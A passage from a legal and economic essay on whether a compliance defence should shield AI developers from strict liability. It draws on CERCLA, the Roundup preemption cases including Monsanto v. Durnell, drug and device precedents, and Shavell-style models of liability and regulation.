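A legislature would also have to decide which claims the exemption leaves in place. CERCLA preserves all common-law claims, including strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. If an AI statute copied that wording, the hospital could lose its strict-liability claim under the statute but bring much the same claim under the common law. A legislature that wanted to preserve only negligence claims would have to state that in the statute.

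### Clean-up costs and injured people

CERCLA does not compensate people for their injuries. Section 101(6) defines "damages" as injury to or loss of natural resources. Someone who develops cancer after drinking from a polluted well has to sue under other laws, whether or not the pollution was permitted. So when Congress exempted permitted releases, it did not take away any claim for personal injury. The exemption mainly affected governments and companies seeking to recover clean-up costs.

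An AI statute would probably cover deaths, injuries and private losses, so the same exemption would take away a victim's strongest claim and might leave her to prove negligence. Polluted towns can also rely on detailed federal water and waste laws, but no comparable body of law covers AI.

CERCLA is a closer guide to the costs of containing an AI accident, such as rebuilding a hospital's computer systems or finding and deleting stray copies of a model. A legislature could exempt permitted releases from liability for those costs and still keep strict liability for injuries to people.

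## What did the glyphosate litigation decide about products the government has approved?

CERCLA leaves most other legal claims in place, but the federal pesticide statute displaces some. In June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held that people with cancer cannot sue the maker of the weedkiller Roundup for leaving a cancer warning off a label that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved. The decision is the strongest recent authority for a company relying on government approval. But it depends on a clause Congress wrote about labels, and the Court did not decide whether approval protects a manufacturer from other kinds of claim.

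### Two provisions of the pesticide statute

The Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA) generally bars companies from selling a pesticide until the EPA has registered it. The manufacturer submits its formula, test results, any evidence of harmful effects and a proposed label, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Monsanto v. Durnell* (2026). Before registering the product, the EPA must determine that the label is not misleading and contains every warning needed to protect health and the environment. The manufacturer must then use that label, and it risks civil and criminal penalties if it makes changes without permission.

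The Roundup litigation turned on two provisions of the Act:

- Under the heading "Uniformity", section 136v(b) stops states from imposing labelling or packaging requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones.
- Under section 136a(f)(2), registration is not "a defense for the commission of any offense" under the Act. It is only prima facie evidence of compliance, meaning evidence that someone can rebut.

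One of those offences is misbranding, which includes selling a pesticide whose label lacks a necessary warning. A company with a valid registration can therefore still be guilty of misbranding, for example if new research reveals a danger the label doesn't mention. People with cancer argued that registration should not excuse a failure to warn under state law either. Manufacturers replied that a jury that demands a new warning imposes a different requirement, which the uniformity clause forbids.

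### Express and implied preemption

The uniformity clause is express preemption. Congress has written down which state rules it wants to displace, and courts decide what the words cover.

Courts can also find preemption without such a clause. This implied preemption arises when Congress has left states no room to regulate a field, as with nuclear safety, or when state law conflicts with federal law. The two conflict if a company cannot obey both, or if the state law would obstruct Congress's purpose.

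Suppose a federal agency approves a label with ten warnings, and a state jury decides that the product needed an eleventh. Under a uniformity clause, the court asks whether the eleventh warning differs from what federal law requires. Without such a clause, it asks whether the company could lawfully have added the warning. If so, the company could have obeyed both laws, so the state claim will usually survive.

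### The peanut farmers

The Supreme Court first interpreted the uniformity clause in detail in *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences LLC* (2005). Twenty-nine Texas peanut farmers had used Strongarm, a new weedkiller that Dow recommended on its label for all areas where peanuts grow. The farmers said the weedkiller damaged their crops and failed to control weeds because their soil was too alkaline. The EPA had registered Strongarm without checking whether it worked, as FIFRA allows.

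The lower court had rejected most of the farmers' claims because a verdict against Dow would have given it a reason to change its label. The Supreme Court found this reasoning too broad. Justice Stevens wrote that a "requirement is a rule of law that must be obeyed", and a verdict that merely gives a company a reason to change its label is not such a rule. Claims over defective design, defective manufacture, careless testing and broken promises could therefore go ahead. Dow could meet those duties by making and testing its product properly, whatever it put on the label.

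The farmers' claims of fraud and failure to warn did concern the label. The Court held that these claims could survive only if state law was parallel to FIFRA, meaning that it required nothing beyond the federal ban on misbranding. The National Agricultural Law Center describes a claim as parallel if violating the state rule would also violate FIFRA. The two laws need not use the same words.

But EPA regulations can make the federal standard more specific. For example, Stevens explained that if a regulation places a pesticide in the "CAUTION" category, a farmer could not claim under state law that the label should have used the stronger word "DANGER".

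*Bates* did not settle whether the EPA's approval of one product's label counts as a federal requirement, as a regulation about signal words for a whole class of pesticides does. This question became important for Roundup. In *Bates*, the EPA had approved Strongarm's label but had never considered whether Dow's recommendation was accurate.

### Roundup and cancer

In 1974 Monsanto began selling Roundup, a weedkiller with glyphosate as its active ingredient, and it became one of the most widely used in the world. In 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic". Since 1991 the EPA has repeatedly found that glyphosate is not likely to cause cancer in people who use it as directed. The cancer agency considers whether a substance can cause cancer at all, while the EPA estimates the risk from ordinary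 use.

California sided with the cancer agency in 2017 and listed glyphosate as a carcinogen. In August 2019 the EPA told manufacturers it would not approve labels with California's cancer warning, which it considered false and misleading, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *EPA Won't Approve Labels That Say Roundup Chemical Causes Cancer*.

By then thousands of people with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, had sued. Bayer took on the claims when it bought Monsanto in 2018. In the first trial, held that year, a San Francisco jury awarded Dewayne Johnson $289 million, which judges later cut to about $20.5 million. Edwin Hardeman won $25 million in a federal case in California. In 2025 a jury in Georgia awarded $2.1 billion.

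These verdicts are a poor guide to the average case. Lieb (2026) reports in *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer over claims Roundup weed killer* that only a couple of dozen of about 200,000 claims have reached a jury, or roughly one in 8,000. Bayer counted favourable outcomes in 17 of the 25 trials before autumn 2026. Even so, the risk of another huge award was expensive for the company. Feeley and Wind (2026) report in *Bayer's Supreme Court Win in Roundup Case No 'Silver Bullet'* that the litigation had wiped more than $60 billion off Bayer's market value by June 2026.

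The federal appeals courts disagreed about whether FIFRA preempted the claims. The Ninth Circuit in 2021 and the Eleventh Circuit in 2024 held that it did not, because state law and the federal ban on misbranding both required adequate warnings. Later in 2024, the Third Circuit held that the claims were preempted. Whether a gardener could bring a claim could therefore depend on where he sued.

### John Durnell's verdict

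John Durnell used Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma. He sued in St. Louis in 2019 with 84 other people, and in 2023 a jury awarded him $1.25 million. MG+M's *Supreme Court's Monsanto Ruling* (2026) identifies the basis of the award as strict-liability failure to warn.

Strict product liability requires a defect in the product, unlike strict liability for blasting or plutonium, and a missing warning can be the defect. Durnell had to prove that Roundup should have carried a warning, but not that Monsanto had been careless.

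The Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the award. It considered the state's rule "fully consistent" with FIFRA. According to FindLaw, it also thought that Monsanto could have asked the EPA to approve a change and explained why it was needed. Monsanto apparently never did.

### How the Supreme Court decided the case

On June 25, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed that decision 7–2 in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*. Justice Kavanaugh wrote the majority opinion, which the law firm Dechert describes in detail.

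Everyone agreed that a duty under state tort law can count as a labelling requirement. Kavanaugh reasoned that federal law required Monsanto to use the label the EPA had approved, which had no cancer warning. Durnell's claim would have required the company to add one. That requirement was both additional to and different from the federal one, so the uniformity clause barred the claim.

Kavanaugh relied heavily on *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), in which a balloon catheter had burst in Charles Riegel's artery. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the catheter after a detailed review, and Medtronic needed further permission to change its design or label in ways that affected safety. The medical device statute has a preemption clause much like FIFRA's. The Court held that FDA approval had created federal requirements, and that the Riegels could not use state law to demand a different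 device. Kavanaugh reasoned that EPA approval of a label has the same effect.

*SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* (Hjelmaas) sets out Durnell's four main arguments against this. The first was that Missouri law and FIFRA impose the same requirements because both require adequate warnings. Kavanaugh replied that this compared the two laws at "far too high a level of generality" and ignored the EPA's specific decision about what an adequate Roundup label contains.

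Durnell also argued that the EPA had exceeded its powers by turning its approvals into binding requirements. Kavanaugh answered that Congress had told the agency to determine whether each label complies with the Act and had let it make regulations.

The third argument relied on section 136a(f)(2), under which registration is no defence to an offence. The Heartland Health Research Alliance (2026) notes that device law has no such provision, which gave Durnell a reason to distinguish *Riegel*. Kavanaugh held that the section covers only EPA enforcement, not state tort suits. In any case, Monsanto relied on the EPA's specific conclusion about cancer, not just on registration. Kavanaugh thought Durnell's reading would cancel the uniformity clause and expose companies to huge liability "for doing what EPA required them to do".

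Finally, Durnell argued that the EPA may be slow to react to new evidence, and that tort claims make up for the delay. Kavanaugh replied that manufacturers must report new safety information, the EPA monitors registered products, and anyone can petition the agency and challenge its answer in court. This reply is weaker than the others, because a petition might change the label for future users but doesn't help someone who is already ill.

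Having found express preemption, the Court did not decide whether implied preemption would also have defeated the claim.

Justice Thomas joined the opinion but doubted that an agency's decision can ever displace state law. The Constitution gives itself, federal laws and treaties priority over state law, and does not mention agencies. No other justice joined him in this doubt. If his view prevailed, official approval would protect companies much less from state claims in every industry.

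### Justice Jackson's dissent

Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, thought the majority had identified the wrong federal requirement. She read the Act as requiring manufacturers never to sell a misbranded pesticide, and the approved label as only the EPA's opinion, at one moment, of how to meet that requirement. Section 136a(f)(2) supports her reading, because it shows Congress expected that an approved label might turn out to be unlawful. She would have let Durnell keep his award because Missouri's rule was parallel to the ban on misbranding. She also thought federal law allowed Monsanto to add a cancer warning without asking first. The Daily Journal's *Bayer Roundup win expected to doom thousands of claims* reports her objection that the ruling left Durnell "without a remedy" for serious harm.

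Her best evidence was *Bates*, where the EPA had approved Strongarm's label too. If approval alone were enough for preemption, the Court could have dismissed the farmers' labelling claims outright instead of sending them back for a comparison of state and federal law.

The majority answered that on questions of safety the EPA's decisions "do reflect EPA's considered judgment". The agency had not examined whether Strongarm worked, but it had examined several times whether glyphosate causes cancer. That distinction is persuasive for glyphosate but harder to apply to a danger that nobody at the EPA had thought about. A future claimant could argue that there was no judgment to respect. Kavanaugh's wording makes this argument difficult, however, because the EPA must decide at registration that the label contains all the necessary warnings, and a court could treat that decision as covering every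 risk.

The majority has the better reading of section 136a(f)(2)'s text, since a state tort claim is not an "offense" under FIFRA. But Jackson used the section to show that having an approved label is different from complying with the Act. That point does not depend on the section applying directly to tort claims, and the majority's reading only partly answers it.

### Which claims survive?

McGraw Hill's *Supreme Court Finds FIFRA Preemption for Failure-to-Warn Claims* (2026) notes that the Court did not expressly address claims of negligence, defective design or defective manufacture. Jennifer Moore, a lawyer who represented Hardeman, said that plaintiffs can still bring design, negligence and consumer-protection claims. Whether such a claim is preempted depends largely on what it would require. If a lawyer relabels a failure to warn as negligence, a court will probably still treat it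 as a demand for a different label.

Bayer argues that *Durnell* bars design claims as well. *Bates* is a serious obstacle, because the Court held there that a duty to design a reasonably safe product is not a labelling requirement. Bayer might do better with implied preemption. It could argue that it was unable to sell a safer version without federal approval, because a manufacturer needs the EPA's permission to change a registered formula.

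The first trial after the ruling concerned a design claim. Theresa Aretino, Cynthia Fernandez and Betty Larkin had used Roundup and developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma, and Fernandez died before the trial began. Their lawyer told the St. Louis jury that Monsanto had never tested the product properly and that "EPA approval of Roundup doesn't mean that it is safe", according to Claims Journal's *Bayer Faces Trial Test of Remaining Roundup Claims After Supreme Court Win* (2026). Bayer's lawyer replied that regulators around the world had reviewed glyphosate for decades.

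*Bayer Wins Roundup Trial as Settlement Decision Looms* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the jury unanimously found for Bayer on October 29. The EPA's assessments could not automatically bar this claim, but Bayer could still use them as evidence that the product was safe, which is how tort law usually treats compliance. This is only one verdict, and Bayer had also been winning most of its trials before *Durnell*.

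Courts are still working out how *Durnell* affects older cases. On October 13 the Supreme Court sent a California man's $28 million award back for reconsideration, according to Law360's *High Court Sends Back $28M Roundup Verdict After Durnell*. At a hearing in July, a federal judge in Massachusetts said *Durnell* did not necessarily defeat a Roundup claim there, according to Law360's *Mass. Judge Says Roundup Suit May Survive Justices' Ruling*. The parties were still arguing the point in November.

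The EPA expected to finish a new review of glyphosate by the end of 2026. If it decided that Roundup needed a cancer warning, the federal requirement would change, and a company that refused to add the warning could face a parallel claim under state law. People who had used the product under the old label would gain little, because the law required that label when they used it.

### The $7.25 billion settlement

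Most claimants will never test these arguments in court. On January 16, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Durnell*, and on February 17 Bayer and lawyers for the claimants filed a nationwide settlement in Missouri. Both sides were limiting their risk, since Bayer would have faced tens of thousands of claims with no defence to them if it had lost in the Supreme Court, and the claimants could have been left with almost nothing if it had won.

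Judge Timothy Boyer approved the settlement on November 20. Bayer will pay up to $7.25 billion over as long as 21 years, including $600 million for lawyers. The agreement also covers people who used Roundup before the settlement was proposed and fall ill later. Average payments range from $10,000 for people diagnosed at 78 or older to $165,000 for some workers who developed an aggressive cancer before age 60. The jury in Durnell's case had awarded him more than seven times that $165,000 average.

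The settlement probably gives people more than they would have won after June. One lawyer, Gerson Smoger, objected that it binds future patients for decades without any chance of punitive damages, while farmers can still buy the product. Bayer has removed glyphosate from the versions it makes for home gardens. The judge thought the company might have sought bankruptcy protection if he had rejected the deal. An appeal was still possible.

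Bayer paid claimants because the law was uncertain. If the Supreme Court had ruled for Monsanto ten years earlier, Bayer would have had much less reason to pay them, regardless of how glyphosate affects human cells.

### Attempts to protect manufacturers by statute

While the courts disagreed, the industry asked legislatures for protection. North Dakota and Georgia passed laws in 2025 that treat an EPA-approved label as sufficient warning of health risks under state law. Iowa and Missouri considered similar bills in 2024 and 2025 but did not enact them.

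These laws are a compliance defence only to claims about warnings, so someone who says that the product itself was defective can still sue. They don't depend on preemption, because a state can change its own tort law.

Michigan went further for medicines in 1995, when it barred most product-liability claims over drugs that the FDA had approved, partly to attract pharmaceutical companies. The law was controversial, and Michigan repealed it in 2023. A state that adopts a compliance defence can therefore repeal it without action by Congress.

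Members of Congress tried to strengthen the federal rule. The Agricultural Labeling Uniformity Act, introduced in 2023, would have stated more clearly that neither states nor courts could require different pesticide warnings. A House committee put similar language into its 2024 farm bill, which Congress did not pass. In 2025 House Republicans added to a spending bill a restriction that would have stopped the EPA from approving labels inconsistent with its own health assessments. Negotiators dropped the restriction in January 2026. The following month, the president's order on glyphosate production offered producers immunity by other means.

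After *Durnell*, manufacturers need these measures much less for warning claims. The failed bills show that Congress was not obviously willing in 2023 to 2025 to grant the protection that the Court later found in text enacted in 1972. That is weak evidence of what the 1972 Congress meant, since a bill can fail for many reasons.

### Why device makers escaped liability and a drug maker did not

A year after *Riegel*, the Supreme Court reached the opposite result for a prescription drug. Diana Levine, a musician in Vermont, had gone to a clinic with a migraine. A clinician injected Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug made by Wyeth, in a way that let it enter an artery. She developed gangrene, and surgeons amputated her hand and then her forearm. Although the FDA had approved the drug's label, a jury thought Wyeth should have warned more strongly against this method of injection, and awarded her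 $7.4 million. The judge reduced the award because the clinic had already settled with her.

In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Court upheld the award by six votes to three. Congress had written a preemption clause for medical devices in 1976 but never one for prescription drugs, so Wyeth had to rely on implied preemption. It argued that it could not have strengthened the warning without breaking federal law. But an FDA regulation let drug makers add some safety warnings before seeking approval. Wyeth offered no clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected a stronger warning, so it could have obeyed both federal and state law.

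The Court reached a different result for generic drugs in *PLIVA, Inc. v. Mensing* (2011). It held that federal law requires a generic manufacturer to copy the brand-name drug's label, so the manufacturer could not add a warning on its own to comply with state law. As a result, two patients harmed by the same drug can have different rights depending on whether the pharmacist gave them the brand-name or the generic version.

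| Product and case | What Congress wrote about state claims | What the agency had decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongarm weedkiller (*Bates*) | Bars different labelling requirements | The EPA had not checked whether the product worked | Parallel labelling claims could continue |
| Roundup (*Durnell*) | The same clause | The EPA had repeatedly found cancer unlikely | The Court barred the warning claim |
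| Balloon catheter (*Riegel*) | Bars different safety requirements for devices | The FDA had approved the device in detail | The Court barred design and warning claims |
| Phenergan (*Wyeth*) | No preemption clause for prescription drugs | The FDA had not rejected a stronger warning | The patient kept her award |
| Generic drugs (*Mensing*) | No preemption clause for prescription drugs | FDA rules required a copy of the brand's label | The Court barred the warning claims |

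Another device case shows that the agency's decision matters even under the same clause. In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the Court let a woman sue over a failed pacemaker. The FDA had allowed the pacemaker onto the market because it was similar enough to older models, without fully reviewing its safety. This check took about 20 hours on average, compared with about 1,200 for the full approval that Medtronic's catheter received.

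A company relying on federal approval therefore needs a statute that covers the type of claim and an agency decision that addresses the point in dispute. *Durnell* was a good case for Monsanto on both requirements, because hardly anyone doubted that a cancer warning belongs on a label and the EPA had considered that warning.

### A missing warning and a dangerous activity

*Durnell* is much less useful to defendants against strict liability for an abnormally dangerous activity, because that kind of claim does not require a different label or a safer design.

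For example, the helicopter operator whose spray ruined the Langans' vegetables in Washington State could have compensated them without changing the pesticide's label. Under the definition in *Bates*, the judgment might have given him a reason to spray less, but it did not require anyone to change the label. FIFRA also lets states restrict or ban the use of a registered pesticide. It would be odd if Congress let a state ban spraying altogether but not make the sprayer pay for the damage.

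A defendant's best reply comes from *Riegel*, where the Court treated tort duties as requirements because the prospect of damages influences how companies behave. It made no exception for the Riegels' strict-liability claim. If a preemption clause covered every state "requirement" relating to safety, as the device clause does, a company could argue that strict liability for its whole activity is one of them. But the Riegels alleged that the catheter was defective, so a court would have to extend the decision to apply it to a claim that alleges no defect.

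The Supreme Court came close to this question in *Mutual Pharmaceutical Co. v. Bartlett* (2013), another generic-drug case. The patient argued that New Hampshire's strict liability only compensated people and did not require the manufacturer to change anything. The majority disagreed, because the state's law required companies to make their products safer. The majority expressly left open whether federal law could preempt absolute liability. Liability for abnormally dangerous activities covers only certain activities and kinds of harm, so it isn't quite absolute, but it is closer to absolute liability than ordinary product liability is.

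This gap would not have helped Durnell much. Courts normally apply this form of strict liability to whoever carries on the activity, and he did the spraying himself. Using weedkiller in a garden is also far too common to qualify under the Restatement. The gap matters most to people who never used the product.

A hospital attacked with an AI model would be in that position. Suppose a federal office had approved the developer's warning to its customers under a statute with the same uniformity clause as FIFRA. A customer who says the warning should have been stronger would have the same problem as Durnell. The hospital never saw the warning, and a stronger one would probably not have stopped the attacker. If the hospital claims that releasing the model was an abnormally dangerous activity, the developer could pay the damages and keep showing customers the approved warning unchanged.

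## Would a compliance defence make dangerous activities safer or riskier?

A legislature writing an AI liability law has to ask whether a compliance defence would make AI safer or riskier. The Supreme Court did not have to ask whether protecting Monsanto from lawsuits would make weedkiller safer, because it decided *Durnell* by interpreting a statute. A full compliance defence would usually make a dangerous activity riskier, because companies would lose their financial reason to take precautions that the regulator had not thought of. But this effect is sometimes small, and under some conditions the defence does more good than harm.

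### What regulators and lawsuits each do well

The standard economic analysis comes from Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, published in a journal the following year, identified four considerations:

- who knows more about the risk, the company or the regulator
- whether the company could pay for all the harm it might cause
- whether victims would actually sue
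- how much each system costs to run

Liability works well when the person creating the risk knows most about it. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gives the example of someone who chops down a tree that hits a neighbour's garage. An official could not have known much about that tree but can easily find out how to pasteurise milk and write a rule about it.

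Liability works badly when the harm could exceed everything the company owns, as when a dam collapses, or when victims can't trace the harm, as with many cancers. A company that expects to pay for only half the harm will take precautions as if the harm were half as large. Lawsuits do cost less than regulation, because they arise only after an accident, whereas a regulator has to check companies even when nothing goes wrong.

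These considerations conflict for frontier AI. Developers know more about their models than officials do, which favours liability. But a model might cause more harm than its developer could pay for, and victims might never find out which model an attacker used. Both problems favour regulation.

### A developer that can pay $3 billion

Suppose an AI model could cause $10 billion of harm, and its developer could pay $3 billion before running out of money. The developer is strictly liable and is considering two precautions.

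Precaution A protects the model's weights against theft. It costs $30 million and cuts the chance of harm by 0.6 percentage points. On average, that prevents $60 million of harm (0.6% of $10 billion), so the precaution is worth its cost to society. But it saves the developer only $18 million in damages (0.6% of $3 billion), so the developer won't pay for it unless a regulator requires it.

Precaution B is a change to the monitoring software that one of the developer's engineers suggests. It costs $2 million and cuts the chance of harm by 0.1 percentage points. On average, this prevents $10 million of harm and saves the developer $3 million. The developer will adopt B even if no rule requires it, provided that victims can still sue a company that complied with the regulations. Under a full compliance defence, B would save the developer nothing, so the developer would not adopt it.

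| Legal arrangement | Precautions taken | Harm prevented, less cost |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability without regulation | B | $8 million |
| The regulator requires A, and compliance is a full defence | A | $30 million |
| The regulator requires A, and strict liability remains | A and B | $38 million |

The defence costs society $8 million in this example, because the regulator did not know about B.

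A defence could still improve safety if the standard were voluntary. Suppose the chance of harm without any precautions is 1.5%, so the developer's expected damages are $45 million. If adopting A gave it a full defence, it would spend $30 million on A to avoid those damages. Society would then gain $30 million, compared with $8 million from liability alone. But a legislature could do better by keeping liability, requiring A and fining developers that don't adopt it. With liability in place, adopting A leaves the developer only $12 million worse off, so a fine of more than $12 million would be enough if it were certain to be imposed. The developer would also still have a reason to adopt B.

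### Why the size of the shortfall matters

Shavell's formal analysis reaches the same conclusion for many companies at once. Each company chooses how much to spend on care, *x*, so as to minimise

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × (the smaller of *h* and *y*)

where *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident, *q* the chance that victims sue, *h* the harm, and *y* the amount the company can pay. Society would prefer to minimise *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*. The company therefore spends too little whenever it might escape a lawsuit or could not pay for all the harm.

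A regulator has a different problem, because it can't see how dangerous each company is and has to set one standard for all of them. That standard is too strict for the safest companies and too lenient for the most dangerous ones. If liability also applies, the more dangerous companies do more than the standard requires, so the regulator can make the standard less strict.

In Shavell's numerical example, companies could cause from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm. With regulation alone, the best standard requires each company to spend $86.12 on care. If companies also face liability, and each can pay $80,000 and has a 90% chance of being sued, the best standard falls to $70. That standard affects only companies that could cause less than about $13,000 of harm, because liability already leads the others to spend more than $70.

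But if companies can pay only $60,000 and have a 50% chance of being sued, the best standard goes back up to $86.12. Liability would lead even the most dangerous company to spend only about $80, so it adds nothing to the standard.

That result limits the case against a compliance defence, because liability improves safety most when a developer has substantial assets at stake. If the AI developer could pay only $1 billion, precaution B would cost it $2 million but reduce its expected liability by only $1 million. It would reject B with or without the defence, so the defence would mainly deprive victims of their share of the $1 billion.

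### Precautions that courts can't check

A compliance defence also removes a benefit that strict liability has over negligence. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, points out that strict liability encourages precautions that a court could not easily identify. A construction firm might replace an old crane because it will have to pay for any accident, even if no victim could prove that a reasonable firm would have bought a new one. An AI developer makes many choices like this, such as how many experienced people to put on its security team.

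Strict liability also affects how much of a dangerous activity a company does. Suppose a developer would earn $20 million from releasing a model that has no wider benefit. Even after every sensible precaution, the model has a 1.5% chance of causing $2 billion of harm, which is $30 million on average. A strictly liable developer that could pay the full $2 billion would not release the model. With a compliance defence, it would release the model, and society would be $10 million worse off on average.

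### When the defence would be better

If the regulator already requires every worthwhile precaution, however, liability cannot reduce harm by prompting more of them. In the earlier example, a regulator that knew about both A and B could require both. Liability would still produce legal bills, and companies might raise their prices to cover them. Philipson, Sun and Goldman (2009) argue on grounds of economic efficiency that FDA-regulated activities should be exempt from product liability.

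The defence also looks better if courts greatly overstate harm. Suppose a model could cause $500 million of harm but a court would award $2 billion, which the developer could pay. A third precaution costs $5 million and cuts the chance of harm by 0.4 percentage points. On average, it prevents $2 million of harm but saves the developer $8 million in damages, so the developer buys it and society loses $3 million. A compliance defence would prevent that waste, but a rule that kept awards closer to the actual harm would also do so while leaving liability in place.

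Overstated awards matter less in a catastrophe. If a model causes $10 billion of harm and a court awards $40 billion, a developer with only $3 billion pays the same $3 billion it would have paid on a correct award. The risk of excessive awards is therefore a stronger reason to allow a defence to medium-sized claims than to the largest ones.

Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, give another reason for a defence. They assume that courts sometimes wrongly blame safe companies, and that society gains more from an activity than the company does. For example, a nuclear plant might make a country less dependent on imported energy, but its owner isn't paid for that. Fear of wrongful liability could stop the owner from building a safe and useful plant. A regulator can help by deciding in advance which designs are safe.

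Regulators also approve unsafe designs by mistake, so Schwartzstein and Shleifer base the defence on whether an unsafe plant would still do more good than harm. If it would, compliance should remove liability completely. If not, compliance should only reduce the damages, so that liability still discourages some unsafe projects. They think a full defence might suit some extremely valuable drugs, but not cars or aircraft.

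An AI model that speeds up medical research could easily be worth more to society than it earns. But if a regulator wrongly approved a model that could help someone make a pathogen, the model would probably do more harm than good. Under the theory, the company should then pay reduced damages rather than have a full defence. The theory is also less useful for strict liability, because it deals with courts' mistakes about whether a company should have taken more care, which courts don't have to decide in strict-liability cases. It also leaves out companies that can't pay.

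### The lawyers' disagreement

Scholars who favour a compliance defence often have medicines in mind, because the FDA examines each new drug before anyone can sell it. Kip Viscusi and co-authors concluded in *Deterring Inefficient Pharmaceutical Litigation* (1994) that tort liability is generally inappropriate when a drug company has complied with the federal statute. Richard Stewart and Peter Schuck have argued for giving regulators' decisions more weight against tort claims. Stewart wanted to limit what he called a dual-track system, in which a company must satisfy both an agency and the courts.

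One of their concerns is that juries see only part of the relevant evidence. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) summarises the argument that, in medical device cases, a jury sees the patient whom the device injured but not the patients it helped. Peter Huber complained in 1985, in a passage Geistfeld quotes, about "a judicial regulatory system that currently runs quite wild".

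Robert Rabin and Geistfeld support a more limited defence. Geistfeld accepts that lawsuits are better suited to isolated accidents, such as a collision at a railroad crossing, than to decisions about how to design a product for a national market. But he does not think tort law needs reform to make courts respect regulation, because courts already defer on safety questions that a regulator has settled. *Regulatory Standards and Products Liability* also defends the existing rule.

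Much of this disagreement is about how good the regulator is. Viscusi's conclusion makes sense if the agency requires both precautions in the earlier example, but is much less convincing if the agency regularly misses the second. A general defence for every regulated industry would apply in both cases.

### What happened to drugs and medical devices

Michigan's former immunity for drug makers looks like a good test of how a compliance defence affects safety. No other state gave drug companies such a broad defence, according to the Michigan Legislature's *Drug Liability Exemption; Eliminate*. Companies lost it only in cases such as fraud in obtaining FDA approval. Supporters had argued that lawsuits left less money for research and discouraged newer, safer drugs. Opponents replied that Michigan already capped some damages and that the number of product cases was falling (Michigan Legislature,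 2023).

The immunity is a poor test of how a compliance defence affects safety, however, because companies sell the same drugs nationwide and only about 3% of Americans live in Michigan. A company that expected to pay $100 million in damages across the country would have saved about $3 million, which is unlikely to change how it tests a drug. The immunity had a much clearer effect on injured people in Michigan, who lost claims that people elsewhere could bring. Since the repeal, drug companies are still presumed not liable, but a victim can rebut that presumption, according to JD Supra.

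Medical devices provide better evidence because *Riegel* changed the law nationwide in 2008, but only for devices that had passed the FDA's full review. *Responses to Liability Immunization* (Gentry and McMichael 2020) found that approvals then rose in high-risk product categories compared with low-risk ones, so companies had evidently been taking liability into account. The increase doesn't show whether patients were better off, since some of the extra devices may have been valuable treatments.

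Galasso and Luo studied 45 leading device makers from 1995 to 2020. While a company was defending a major group of lawsuits, which took about seven years on average, it was around 40% less likely to apply to introduce new products in the same category. Applications recovered about two years after the litigation ended. The company did not cut back in other categories, and its patenting did not slow down.

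The same study found that devices introduced during or after litigation were safer. A smaller share of their reported problems involved injury or death, and companies filed more safety patents. Galasso and Luo did not know how often doctors used each device, so they could not measure the risk per patient. Still, the results suggest that lawsuits delayed some products and made others safer.

Liability can do more damage when it falls on suppliers. After a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a material for the implants. Galasso and Luo's earlier study, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, found that the increased risk to suppliers sharply reduced innovation in medical implants. Large suppliers earned little from these sales compared with what they could lose, so they left the market. A cloud company that earns a small fee from a dangerous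 AI model might do the same. That is a reason to choose carefully which companies to hold liable, but it doesn't show that the developer needs a defence.

### Device makers that lost their protection

*Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) provides the closest test of a compliance defence. The FDA places medical devices in three classes by risk. In the 1990s, FDA clearance gave the makers of many moderate-risk devices substantial protection from lawsuits. When the agency moved some of these devices to the lowest-risk class, their makers no longer needed clearance but also lost the protection.

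Rogers compared these devices with similar ones whose class had not changed. Hospitalisations linked to the reclassified devices were 61–71% lower than they would otherwise have been. The chance that a new patent emphasised safety roughly doubled. Deaths probably fell too, but this is less certain because they had averaged only 0.2 a year for each type of device.

Two further results suggest that liability was an important cause. Larger companies, which could not easily avoid paying by going bankrupt, improved safety more than smaller ones. This matches Shavell's prediction that liability has less effect on companies that can't pay. And when the FDA relaxed its rules in 2015 for devices whose makers had no liability protection to lose, safety did not improve.

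The study is strong evidence that ending a compliance defence can make products safer, but it doesn't show that frontier AI needs less regulation. The devices were mostly simple products, such as ventilator tubing, that doctors had used for decades. Safety improved more for older types of device, and Rogers estimates that moving a device to the lowest class makes it more dangerous until about 63 years after it first appears. By then, companies and regulators know how it usually fails, whereas frontier AI models are only a few years old.

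### Does liability discourage developers from looking for danger?

The example with precautions A and B assumes that the developer knows its risks. Ramakrishnan points out that developers have to investigate to find them, and that a lawyer might later use the results against the company. A company may therefore avoid investigating, or keep quiet about what it finds. Because society relies heavily on these same companies to discover the risks, Ramakrishnan calls liability on its own "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse".

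Evidence from medical devices supports the point about disclosure. Between 1999 and 2019, the FDA let makers of about 100 kinds of device send many of their problem reports to a non-public database, which received 5.8 million reports. Galasso and Luo found that public reports made lawsuits more likely, whereas additional hidden reports did not. They also note that lawyers advise companies to be careful about redesigning a product during litigation, because victims may present the new design as proof that the old one was defective.

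Strict liability reduces part of this problem. In a negligence case, a test that reveals a danger can help prove that the developer was careless to release the model. A strictly liable developer has to pay whether or not it knew about the danger, so it has more reason to find and fix it. It still has a reason to keep its test results secret, because publishing them could help victims prove that the model caused their injuries or persuade a jury to award punitive damages.

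A compliance defence could encourage disclosure if developers earned it by reporting what they found. But a defence that depended only on passing a list of tests would give them little reason to look for dangers the tests did not cover. A legislature could instead require disclosure and stop victims from using the disclosed results as evidence of fault. Ramakrishnan proposes regulation in which officials or neutral experts check that developers investigate their models properly.

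### Why Weil wants liability beside regulation

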